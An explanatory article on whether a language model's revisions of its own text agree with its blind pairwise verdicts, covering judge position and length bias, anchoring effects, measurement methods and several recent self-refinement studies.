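# Whether a language model's revisions of its own text agree with its pairwise preferences

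## What does it mean for a model's revisions to agree with its preferences?

People use large language models both to write and to judge writing. Suppose a user asks a model for a paragraph explaining why a town has closed a bridge, then asks for an improved version, and the model returns a longer and smoother paragraph. When the user pastes both paragraphs into a new conversation, without saying where they came from, and asks which is better, the model picks the original.

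The rewrite may have made the paragraph worse, in which case the later answer was right. The rewrite may also have been fine and the later answer wrong, or chance may have decided one of the two. A single case isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. The general question is whether a model that tries to improve its own text moves it toward versions that it ranks higher when asked directly. This matters whenever a model revises its work before a person reads it, because people who set up such a system assume that each revision is an improvement, at least by the model's own standard.

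Here, the *draft* is the text before the request to improve it, and the *revision* is the text after. *Self-revision* is a model's rewriting of its own text. A *pairwise verdict* is a model's answer when asked which of two texts is better. Saying that a model "prefers" a text means only that the model tends to choose it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same behavioural sense, which leaves aside whether a model feels anything.

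### How a model drafts and revises

A language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

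A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and about 55% and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

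At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different texts. A different word early in the text changes the probabilities of all the words after it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on model-written programs, notes that two completions may differ by only one renamed variable or may use entirely different algorithms.

The variation often remains even at temperature 0, which in theory should remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to how servers group users' requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result: (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server groups more requests together when it is busy, and the size of the group can change the order of the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny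 numerical difference is enough to change which one the model picks.

The bridge example therefore contains at least three draws: the draft, the revision and the verdict. If the model would choose the revision in seven out of ten fresh conversations, a single test would still look like the case above three times in ten, so claims about agreement have to rest on many pairs.

Self-revision can be as simple as a second prompt that asks for a better version. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues call this direct refinement in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They distinguish it from three-stage methods, in which a model writes a response, a model gives feedback on it, and a model uses the feedback to rewrite it.

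The best-known historical example of the three-stage method is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model does all three jobs, with no extra training. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure as producing a sequence of texts y<sup>(0)</sup>, y<sup>(1)</sup>, y<sup>(2)</sup> and so on. The model writes y<sup>(0)</sup>, evaluates it and produces feedback, for instance that the paragraph about the bridge never mentions the detour. It then uses the feedback to write y<sup>(1)</sup>, which it evaluates in the next round. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the quality of the output seems to have stopped changing.

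This basic loop does not require comparing the old text with the new one. The feedback concerns one text at a time, and y<sup>(1)</sup> replaces y<sup>(0)</sup> because it came later. A convergence test can stop the loop, but it does not restore an earlier version. If the rewrite adds the detour and loses a clear opening sentence, the loop can continue from the weaker paragraph. A developer can add a comparison, but the result then depends on whether the model's verdicts are reliable.

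The case for trusting a model's revisions usually starts from the idea that judging is easier than writing. Kamoi and colleagues identify the hypothesis behind self-correction as a version of this idea, that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them. Their survey gives some reason for doubt. Outside tasks that suit self-correction unusually well, they found no earlier study in which it succeeded with feedback only from a prompted model, and they identified the feedback as the bottleneck. That conclusion covers models up to 2024 and mostly concerns whether answers improved, which is different from whether a model prefers its own edits.

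Kamoi and colleagues also criticise experiments that start with worse drafts than the model could have written. The same flaw would spoil a test of agreement. If a model writes a careless paragraph because the prompt was weak, its preference for its own careful rewrite is little evidence that its revisions generally agree with its preferences.

### Verdicts, scores and the Bradley-Terry formula

A tester gets a pairwise verdict by giving the model the original task and the two texts, labelled A and B, and asking which is better. The reply is sampled text and can depend on which text comes first, so careful testers ask twice with the positions swapped. The bridge example uses a fresh conversation because a model that has just revised a paragraph, and can still see the request to improve it, is poorly placed to judge the result independently. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited*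 that when related questions share one chat session, a model's earlier answers can make its later ones more consistent with them.

Comparisons are most useful where no answer key exists. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. People can say which poem they like better, even though nobody can mark either one correct.

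Developers also turn comparisons into scores by training a *reward model* on them, which gives a text a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that accompanies Lambert's course, describes the usual method. Engineers add a small layer to a language model to convert the model's internal representation of a text into one score. They then train the model and the new layer together on pairs of texts in which people, or sometimes other models, have marked a winner.

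The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If texts A and B have scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the revision scores 2 and the draft scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives the revision a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

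Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to the known winners. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual winner. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the revision won and about 1.31 if the draft won. Reducing the total penalty over thousands of pairs raises the scores of winning texts relative to those of losing ones.

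Putting everything on one scale requires assumptions about preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions, including that a single score determines preferences and that preferences are transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It adds that real preferences often violate them. A revision may be clearer than the draft but also duller, and using a single score means trading clarity against liveliness at some fixed rate.

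A reward model's score and a model's own choice between two texts are different kinds of evidence. The reward model scores each text separately, so the order of the texts cannot affect its scores. But it is usually a different model from the one that wrote the text, and it was trained on someone else's judgments. Researchers at Anthropic used such a model to score successive revisions in their 2022 work on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. These scores show whether the revisions moved toward what the reward model rates highly, but they are only indirect evidence of whether the writing model would choose its own revisions.

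### Is an edit a revealed preference?

Economists distinguish between a *stated preference*, which is what someone reports wanting, and a *revealed preference*, which is what an observer infers from that person's choices. Paul Samuelson pioneered the revealed preference approach in 1938 to study consumers through their purchases. The two kinds of preference often differ, partly because people give nothing up by stating a preference and may describe their ideals more than their habits.

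Gu and colleagues applied the distinction to language models. They define a model's stated preference as the principle it favours when asked a general question, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. Its revealed preference is the principle behind its choice in a specific scenario, such as a driverless car heading toward five pedestrians. A "preference deviation" occurs when the two principles differ.

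A model's edit resembles a revealed preference for the revision over the draft, because editing is something the model does. Its verdict resembles a stated preference, because the model reports it when asked. On this reading, the model's revealed and stated preferences conflict in the bridge example.

The analogy is weaker for edits, because an instruction to improve a text asks for a change. A shopper who is told to buy something other than coffee and returns with tea has not shown a preference for tea over coffee. Similarly, a model asked to improve a good paragraph will usually change something, because returning it untouched looks like a failure to follow the instruction. Explicit permission to leave the text alone would bring the edit closer to a free choice, although the model may still treat the request as a sign that something needs fixing.

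Revising a draft also differs from choosing between coffee and tea because the model doesn't have both options when it starts. It has only the draft, and it commits to the revision one token at a time. The pairwise judgment may therefore be the first time it compares the two complete texts.

Wang and colleagues use a stricter standard for revealed preferences, counting a choice only if the model has to carry it out. In their experiments, a model that picks one of two tasks must then perform it. They object that the scenarios in Gu and colleagues' study were hypothetical, so the model's answers had no consequences. An edit meets this standard only in part, because the model does produce the new text but doesn't choose between two options. An ordinary pairwise verdict falls short because the model doesn't have to act on its choice. It would come closer to the standard if the model then had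 to continue working from the paragraph it picked.

The usual instinct in economics to believe a purchase over a survey answer does not transfer well to a model's edits and verdicts. When the two conflict, the model may have made the edit only because it was instructed to, whereas it gave the verdict after seeing both texts. But the verdict has weaknesses too, such as its sensitivity to order. Even in people, choice and preference are not the same thing, as Lambert notes in summarising a 1973 argument by the economist Amartya Sen. The terms borrowed from economics help distinguish two kinds of behaviour, but they cannot settle which of them shows what the model "really" prefers.

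### Three possible outcomes

There are three possible outcomes when a model compares a draft with its revision. It may prefer the revision, so its edit and its verdict agree. It may prefer the draft, as in the bridge example, so they conflict. Or it may be unable to tell the two apart, which makes them an *indistinguishable pair* and counts as no preference in either direction. A common sign of an indistinguishable pair is that the verdict depends on the order of the texts. For example, the model may pick whichever comes first, even after the tester swaps them.

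When a model prefers neither the original nor its revision, the pair is indistinguishable, and the revision does not contradict the model's preferences. This is still useful for a developer to know, because the extra computation produced no improvement that the model itself can detect.

A test that demands A or B every time hides cases where the model has no preference. If a model could never tell its revisions from its drafts and answered at random, a forced choice would show it preferring the draft in about half of all pairs. Its lack of preference would look like frequent self-contradiction. Lambert's lecture describes the same design decision in collecting human judgments. Some rating scales include a middle point for a tie, while an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models forced annotators to lean one way.

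Models often use a neutral option when they have one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. The study involved no revised texts, so it didn't measure how often a model finds its draft and its revision equal. Still, the results make it risky to treat every choice as a preference when a model has no neutral option.

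## How can the agreement be measured?

To measure agreement, a tester collects a model's drafts, revisions and pairwise verdicts in separate conversations. For each writing task, the procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a draft in response to an ordinary prompt.
2. The tester asks the model to improve the draft. In a separate conversation, the tester makes the same request but adds that the model may return the text unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
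3. The tester asks for a pairwise verdict on the two texts in a fresh conversation, then for another in a second fresh conversation with the positions swapped.
4. The tester repeats step 3 several times and takes the majority verdict in each order.
5. The revision wins if the model picks it in both orders, and loses if the model picks the draft in both. If the verdict flips with the order, or the model calls the texts equal, the pair is indistinguishable.

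Nothing in step 3 should reveal which text is the revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) judges refined answers with a prompt that attributes the texts to "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", allows a tie, and includes an instruction to ignore order and length. The tester must also turn off response caching, which would return a stored answer instead of a new verdict. The validation procedure proposed in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) requires turning off caching, presenting the texts in both orders, and running at least three repeats.

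Drafts that the model leaves unchanged should be counted separately. Suppose the model leaves 30 of 100 drafts unchanged when it is allowed to, and it prefers its other 70 revisions to the original drafts at a higher rate than when it had to revise all 100. Some of that increase may come only from skipping drafts that the model would otherwise have edited for no reason.

The unchanged drafts can still serve as controls. If a tester presents the same text as both A and B, any winner is a false preference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes such a check on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, with 40 calls each for ordinary text, empty text and blank spaces. The model named a winner in all 80 calls with empty text or blank spaces and in none of the 40 with ordinary text. The pooled false-preference rate of 67% is therefore not a useful measure of how the model judges actual writing.

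### Agreement over all pairs and over decided pairs

Let W be the number of revisions that win, L the number that lose, and I the number of indistinguishable pairs. Three rates describe the result:

$$\text{agreement over all pairs} = \frac{W}{W+L+I}$$

$$\text{agreement over decided pairs} = \frac{W}{W+L}$$

$$\text{decided share} = \frac{W+L}{W+L+I}$$

The first rate equals the second multiplied by the third.

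In an invented example, a model revises 100 drafts and then compares each revision with its draft in both orders. It prefers the revision in 48 pairs and the draft in 12, and its preference changes with the order in the other 40. Agreement is 48% over all pairs but 80% over the decided pairs, which make up 60% of the total.

Either agreement rate is misleading on its own. The 80% leaves out the two fifths of edits on which the model reached no stable verdict. The 48% could suggest that the model rejects most of its edits, when it preferred the draft only 12 times. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing the decided share, which it calls winner coverage, together with the rate of order disagreement.

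Their experiment had four AI judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. It also shows that calling two texts "indistinguishable" describes a judge's verdicts more than the texts' similarity. Pairs on which a judge changed its choice when the order was swapped were barely more alike than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 on a measure where 1 is the closest match. The researchers suggest that judges choose by position when they have trouble telling which text is better.

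Each pair still needs to be judged in both orders when the judge can call a tie. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to a simple preference question, verdicts changed with the order more often in six of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. Some judges called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. Disagreement between orders fell by 44% to 65% when each judge first analysed the summaries separately and then compared them on each criterion with ties allowed, compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that had neither the analysis nor the ties.

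### What coin tosses and position bias would produce

A judge that tosses a fair coin for every verdict will, on average, pick the revision in both orders for 25% of pairs (1/2 × 1/2) and the draft in both orders for another 25%. Its verdict flips on the remaining 50%. A judge that always picks the first text chooses the draft in one order and the revision in the other, so its verdict flips on every pair.

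Most judges fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *p* be the probability that a judge picks the revision when it comes first, and *q* the probability when it comes second. If the calls are independent, the expected results for that pair are:

$$\text{win} = pq \qquad \text{loss} = (1-p)(1-q)$$

$$\text{flip} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

A judge without position bias has *p* = *q*, so its expected flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50% (when *p* = 1/2). A flip rate well above 50% on many pairs is therefore evidence of position bias.

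| Judge | Wins | Losses | Flips | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 48% | 12% | 40% | 48% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first text | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| Picks each revision 70% of the time | 49% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 84% |

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts after an order swap for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen-3-4B and 76% with Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B's rate is higher than random choice would produce, which is half of pairs with two equally likely answers and two thirds if ties are a third.

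Position bias can also be strong when fewer than half the pairs flip. A judge with no position bias should change its verdict about as often after the texts are swapped as it does on identical repeats. In one of the tests by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts on identical repeats but flipped on about 46% of pairs after a swap, so randomness explains almost none of those flips. For GPT-OSS-120b, the figures were about 15% and 24%, so randomness explains a much larger share.

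The direction of the flips also helps distinguish position bias from randomness, since random flips should divide evenly between the two positions. The share of pairs in which a judge picks whichever text is shown first in both orders, minus the share in which it picks whichever is shown second, equals the average of *p* − *q*. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of summary judgments, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-affected verdict pairs, of which 794 favoured the second position, one favoured the first, and 113 followed neither pattern.

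The position that judges favour can depend on the prompt. In seven of the eight settings that Zarei and colleagues tested, judges more often favoured the summary next to the source article, whether that was the first or the second. A tester who moves the task description between experiments may therefore reverse the bias.

Newer models are often more consistent, but not always. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges in March and April 2026 and found a median flip rate of 9% on a set of general chatbot answers and 17% on a harder set with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set.

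### Why repeats limit the agreement rate

A judge that changes its mind about the same pair cannot show perfect agreement with anything, including its own edits. Repeat agreement is the probability that two verdicts on the same pair in the same order match. When averaged over the two orders, it sets a limit on the decided share:

$$\text{decided share} = \text{repeat agreement} - (p-q)^2$$

The squared term can't be negative, so the expected share of decided pairs never exceeds repeat agreement. Every win is a decided pair, so expected agreement over all pairs can't exceed repeat agreement either. With one verdict per order, a judge that repeats its verdict 85% of the time has an expected agreement rate of at most 85%, even if it leans toward every revision.

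The last row of the table shows how much this matters. A judge that picks each revision 70% of the time, regardless of position, produces nearly the same counts as the invented example. Those counts could equally come from a judge with firm preferences on 60 pairs and pure position bias on the other 40. Repeating each comparison in the same order separates the two explanations, because only the first judge would often change its answer.

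Repeats also change the agreement rate. If the 70% judge gives eleven verdicts in each order and the tester takes the majority, the revision wins 85% of pairs, up from 49% with one verdict in each order. Only the number of repeats has changed, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the tester reports that number.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for their pair. The majority among 11 verdicts had, on average, a 95% chance of matching the majority among all 50, but the least stable pairs needed 15 verdicts. Yagubyan deliberately used pairs that were close in quality. The order within each pair varied at random, so the figures combine position bias with other variation.

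Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same material at that setting. Verdicts changed at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. The changes were concentrated in close calls, which are likely when a judge compares a draft with a light revision of it.

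But high repeat agreement is not evidence of sound judgment, because a model can repeat the same bias every time. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency across repeats, yet its choices between the two positions were 19 percentage points away from an even split.

### Length and mismatched criteria

Revisions often differ from drafts in length, and length can influence a verdict. When Zarei and colleagues let models write summaries freely, the longer one won 74% of decided pairs, although the two differed by only about 14 words on average. They then used a program to count the words and sent summaries back for rewriting until almost all were within 10% of a target length. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

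Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges. The difference may arise because they used answers to varied questions, while the summaries were near-paraphrases of one another. A draft and its revision are probably more like the summaries. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote pairs so that the worse answer became the longer one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then changed 11% of its previously correct verdicts, and o4-mini changed 31%.

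A tester can control for length by asking for a revision within 10% of the draft's length and checking it with a word counter. But if the paragraph about the closed bridge never mentioned the detour, a good revision might need to be longer, and a strict limit could force the model to cut something else to make room. A tester can instead leave length free and report agreement separately for revisions that grew, shrank or stayed about the same length.

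A mismatch can also arise because the two prompts use different criteria. If the revision prompt is "make this clearer" and the comparison prompt is about which text is better overall, the model may improve clarity and still prefer the original because it is livelier, without being inconsistent. Using identically worded criteria in both prompts controls for this.

Small differences in the wording of a judging prompt can change the verdict. Yagubyan found that two equivalent versions gave different majority verdicts in 25% of the cases tested. The criterion also affects how many pairs a judge can decide. In the most stable setup that Zarei and colleagues tried, median order disagreement was 43% when judges compared how much important information the summaries contained and 4% when they compared fluency.

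### Revision labels and earlier scores

If the prompt labels one text as the revision, the judge may respond to the label. Software that refines text in a loop often also gives the judge details such as the number of attempts and the score of an earlier version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these details on eight models in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. The models scored texts one at a time, and another model had written them, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether a model prefers its own revisions.

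The researchers prepared 20 texts of moderate to good quality and kept them fixed. Each judge scored every text from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The first gave no background information, and the second described the text as a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a made-up earlier score, chosen at random below the acceptance threshold of 4. The experiment produced 185,271 usable scores.

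Adding all the background information clearly lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, compared with adding none. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but did not clearly change for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of texts that reached the acceptance threshold fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, even though the texts were identical.

The revision label alone generally had a smaller effect. For GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, the average score was 5.00 with no information, 4.80 with the revision label, and 4.36 when the attempt number and earlier score were also given. It made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It is unclear how much of the drop from 4.80 to 4.36 came from the score itself, because the attempt number was added at the same time.

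Kapetanovic and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to recheck 222 messages that an older system had put in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them with no background information and 23.0% when the prompt described a revision. When the prompt included the earlier wrong answer, it corrected only 11.3%.

Telling the judge to ignore the background information did not reliably solve the problem. On one summarization task, scores dropped by about as much with the instruction as without it. In a test with messages that the older system had classified correctly, the instruction prevented the average loss of accuracy. Leaving labels, attempt numbers and earlier scores out of the verdict prompt is safer.

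Wording can suggest that an answer is a revision without labeling it as one. Zhou and colleagues placed the better of two answers first and inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before the second, which made the second look like a reconsidered version. Judges then changed between 7% and 34% of the verdicts they had previously gotten right. Some of those verdicts might have changed if the comparison had been repeated without the phrase, but this test is closer to a pairwise comparison of draft and revision than the scoring experiment is.

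In an older test, from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), six models scored refined answers with and without seeing the history of the refinement. Four gave slightly higher scores when they saw the history and two gave lower ones, with no change larger than 0.3 points. The history included the original answer, so the test didn't separate the effect of knowing that an answer had been refined from the effect of having the original to compare it with.

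### Accepting an edit and revising again

Instead of asking for a pairwise verdict, a tester can also look for a mismatch by showing a model its draft with one proposed edit and asking whether to accept it. This is closer to how people use editing software, and it ties the answer to a specific change.

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used this design with 85 drafts that broke a simple rule, such as including a certain word. A program confirmed that each edit fixed the problem without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model made the same decision in a new conversation. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

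The comparison changes both the conversation and the model, and some outside models were much stricter than others. A tester could isolate the effect of the conversation by giving the same edit to the same model in a new conversation. Acceptance also depends on how the edits are presented. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers offered several near-duplicate fixes at once, and models accepted only about 44% of them, often calling the others redundant. With one fix per draft, acceptance rose to 84%.

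Acceptance is an imperfect measure because a model might approve almost any reasonable edit. Testers can check for this by reversing the proposal, much as they would swap the order of two texts to check for position bias. They present the revision as the current text and offer the draft's wording as the edit. A model with a stable preference should accept one proposal and reject the other. If it accepts both, its approval shows only that it tends to go along with suggestions.

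Another option is to give the model its revision in a fresh conversation, without the draft, and ask it to improve the text. Suppose the draft says that the town "closed" the bridge, the revision says "shut down", and the second revision returns to "closed". This reversal suggests that the model was varying the wording more than improving it.

A model that revises its own revision will rarely restore the original draft word for word, so it is more useful to measure the share of individual changes that the model reverses. A low share is weak evidence of agreement, since the model may have chosen a third wording instead of keeping its first change. The tester should again allow the model to leave the text unchanged.

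### How many pairs are enough?

Small tests leave a wide range of possible agreement rates. Zhou and colleagues measure this uncertainty with the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. If a share *s* of *n* decided pairs favours the revision, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The table applies it to invented results in which 60% of pairs are decided, as in the earlier example.

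| Pairs tested | Decided pairs | Revisions that win | Observed agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 83% | 55% to 95% |
| 100 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 80% | 77% to 83% |

With ten pairs, the result is compatible with a model that prefers its drafts slightly more often than its revisions. With twenty, an even split is unlikely, but the preference for revisions could be anywhere from slight to nearly universal.

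The simpler interval formula in many textbooks makes small tests look more certain than they are, as Ayyagari notes, citing 2025 work by Bowyer and colleagues. If the revision wins all six decided pairs, that formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 61% to 100%.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but ten revisions of the same draft share its subject and flaws, and ten verdicts on one pair don't show how the model treats other texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore based their intervals on the 20 writing tasks rather than the 185,271 scores. Once each pair has a few repeats, a tester with a limited budget usually learns more by adding new tasks.

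## After revising, does the model prefer the new version?

Few experiments have had one model revise a text and then choose between the versions. In those few, the model usually prefers its first revision of a weak draft, but the preference fades as it keeps revising. In 60 blind comparisons that tested later edits, five models preferred the new version's output 9 times and the old version's 11 times. In the other 40, their choice changed with the order in which the outputs were shown.

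Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

### Refining until the new answer loses

In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) use a loop of revision and pairwise comparison to produce better answers for training other models. A model receives a question and an answer, writes feedback on the answer, and rewrites it. A judge then scores the old and new answers on criteria such as accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and picks the one with the higher total. If the new answer wins, the loop continues from it, for up to ten rounds. Otherwise the loop stops and keeps the old answer.

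To test whether the verdicts were stable, the researchers showed the judge each pair ten times with the positions randomized. For the first refinement, all the repeats agreed with the original verdict. Agreement fell to 80% within the first four refinements. For the last pair in each chain, where the judge had ended the loop by rejecting the new answer, agreement was near 50%, about what chance would produce.

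These percentages don't show how often the judge prefers revisions in general, because they cover only accepted revisions. Those have already won once, so they are more likely than the average revision to win again. Suppose that half of all revisions are clear improvements, which the judge picks 90% of the time, and the other half make no difference, so the judge picks them 50% of the time. Across all revisions, the judge picks the new version 70% of the time. But clear improvements make up 64% of the accepted revisions, so when the judge compares accepted revisions with the originals again, it picks the new version 76% of the time.

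In general, let *p* be the probability that the judge picks the revision in a given pair, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. Then

$$\text{repeat wins among accepted revisions} = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} \geq E[p]$$

The two sides are equal only when *p* is the same for every pair.

Selection also affects the end of the chain. In the same example, 83% of the rejected revisions make no difference, and the other 17% are clear improvements that lost by chance. A second verdict would overturn 57% of the rejections. A repeat rate near 50% at the stopping point therefore means that the loop tends to stop on close comparisons, not that revision has stopped helping.

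Later pairs have passed more filters than early ones, because a fourth refinement exists only if the judge has already approved three. On a dataset of 78,000 questions, most chains had only one or two refinements, so the 80% figure applies to a minority of unusually successful chains.

But selection alone can't explain the high early figures, because accepted revisions would have won only half of their repeat comparisons if the judge had chosen at random every time. The judge did have a stable preference for the first refinements, whether for their quality or something else, such as length.

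It is less clear that the model expressing this preference also wrote the revisions. According to a footnote in the paper, the same model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, both revises and judges. But a table caption lists GPT-4 as the judge unless otherwise specified, and the description of the repeated verdicts doesn't name a model. If GPT-4 judged another model's rewrites, the results are only indirect evidence of whether a model prefers its own revisions.

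Many of the starting answers came from public datasets, and some were deliberately bad. In those cases, the first refinement improved text the model hadn't written, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about self-revision. Agreement fell in the later pairs, where the refining model had written both answers.

Cayir and colleagues also ran the loop without a judge, keeping every revision. The fifth refinement beat the second in only 33% of comparisons, versus 81% when a judge approved each step. The ninth beat the sixth in 40%. GPT-4 was the default judge, so it probably judged these comparisons.

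The 33% figure better reflects revisions in general, because no earlier verdict had filtered them. In one example, a one-sentence description of summer became wordier as the model kept refining it. The gap between 33% and 81% exaggerates the benefit of a judge, since the 81% covers only questions on which the judge had approved five revisions in a row. Comparing the two loops' final answers is a fairer test. GPT-4 preferred each loop's answers about equally often after one or two rounds, but after more rounds it preferred those from the loop with a judge up to 72.5% of the time.

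### Offering the unchanged text as an option

*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT, 2026) tested a loop that compares a text with two new versions of it. The model criticises the text in one conversation, writes a revision in another, and in a third merges the old text with the revision, taking the best parts of each. Three judges in fresh conversations then rank the three versions without knowing which is which. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. The unchanged text wins ties, and the loop stops when it wins twice in a row.

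In the main experiments, the same Claude model wrote and judged all the versions, so self-preference could not favour one over another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on an open-ended task, designing a notification system, the unchanged text won only 6 of 50 rounds. It would have won more than a third if the judges had ranked at random. The merged version won more than 30 rounds, so the model tended to prefer a changed text.

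On a narrower task, a 500-word startup pitch based on eight fixed facts, the unchanged text won 4 of 10 rounds, the merged version won 6, and the plain revision won none. Limits on length and content seem to leave less room for changes the model prefers, although this compares only two tasks.

Merging may succeed because the model can compare two finished texts before it writes, whereas a model that revises has only the draft. But merging also adds another round of work, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

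When the researchers removed the merging step from a run with Claude Sonnet 4, the unchanged text beat the revision in the first two rounds, which ended the loop. With the merging step included, the revision won 9 of 24 rounds, the merged version 11 and the unchanged text 4. Two losses are too few to show that Sonnet 4 generally rejects its own revisions.

The text also didn't always improve over many rounds, even when every replacement had won its own vote. In another Sonnet 4 run, six of seven judges preferred the text after round 15 to the text after round 25.

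### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to write and rewrite their own system prompts. Each model began with an empty prompt. In every round, it read the current version, wrote one or more candidates, and tested them in conversations with a copy of itself. It then adopted a candidate or declared that it had finished.

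Stroganov later checked whether the same model could detect a difference made by the adopted edits. The check used runs with the instruction to "create a better version of yourself" and covered five models, because the sixth, Gemini-3 Pro, was no longer available. For each of 58 edits, the model answered one or two questions it had written for its own tests, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. It then judged each pair of answers blind, in both orders, while running under the old prompt.

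Each cell in the table gives wins for the new prompt, wins for the old prompt, and indistinguishable pairs.

| Model | All comparisons | First prompt against no prompt | Later edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 3 / 1 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 / 4 / 12 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 / 8 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
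| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |
| All five | 18 / 16 / 42 | 9 / 5 / 2 | 9 / 11 / 40 |

The model's preferences agree with its revisions in 24% of all 76 pairs and in 53% of the 34 decided pairs. The 95% interval for the second figure is 37% to 69%, so the data are compatible with no overall preference for either version.

The model's first prompt won more often than its later edits did. Compared with the model's default behaviour, the first prompt won 9 of the 14 decided pairs. The later comparisons were between two self-written prompts, which is closer to ordinary self-revision. In those, the new prompt won 9 of 20 decided pairs, and two thirds of all the pairs were indistinguishable.

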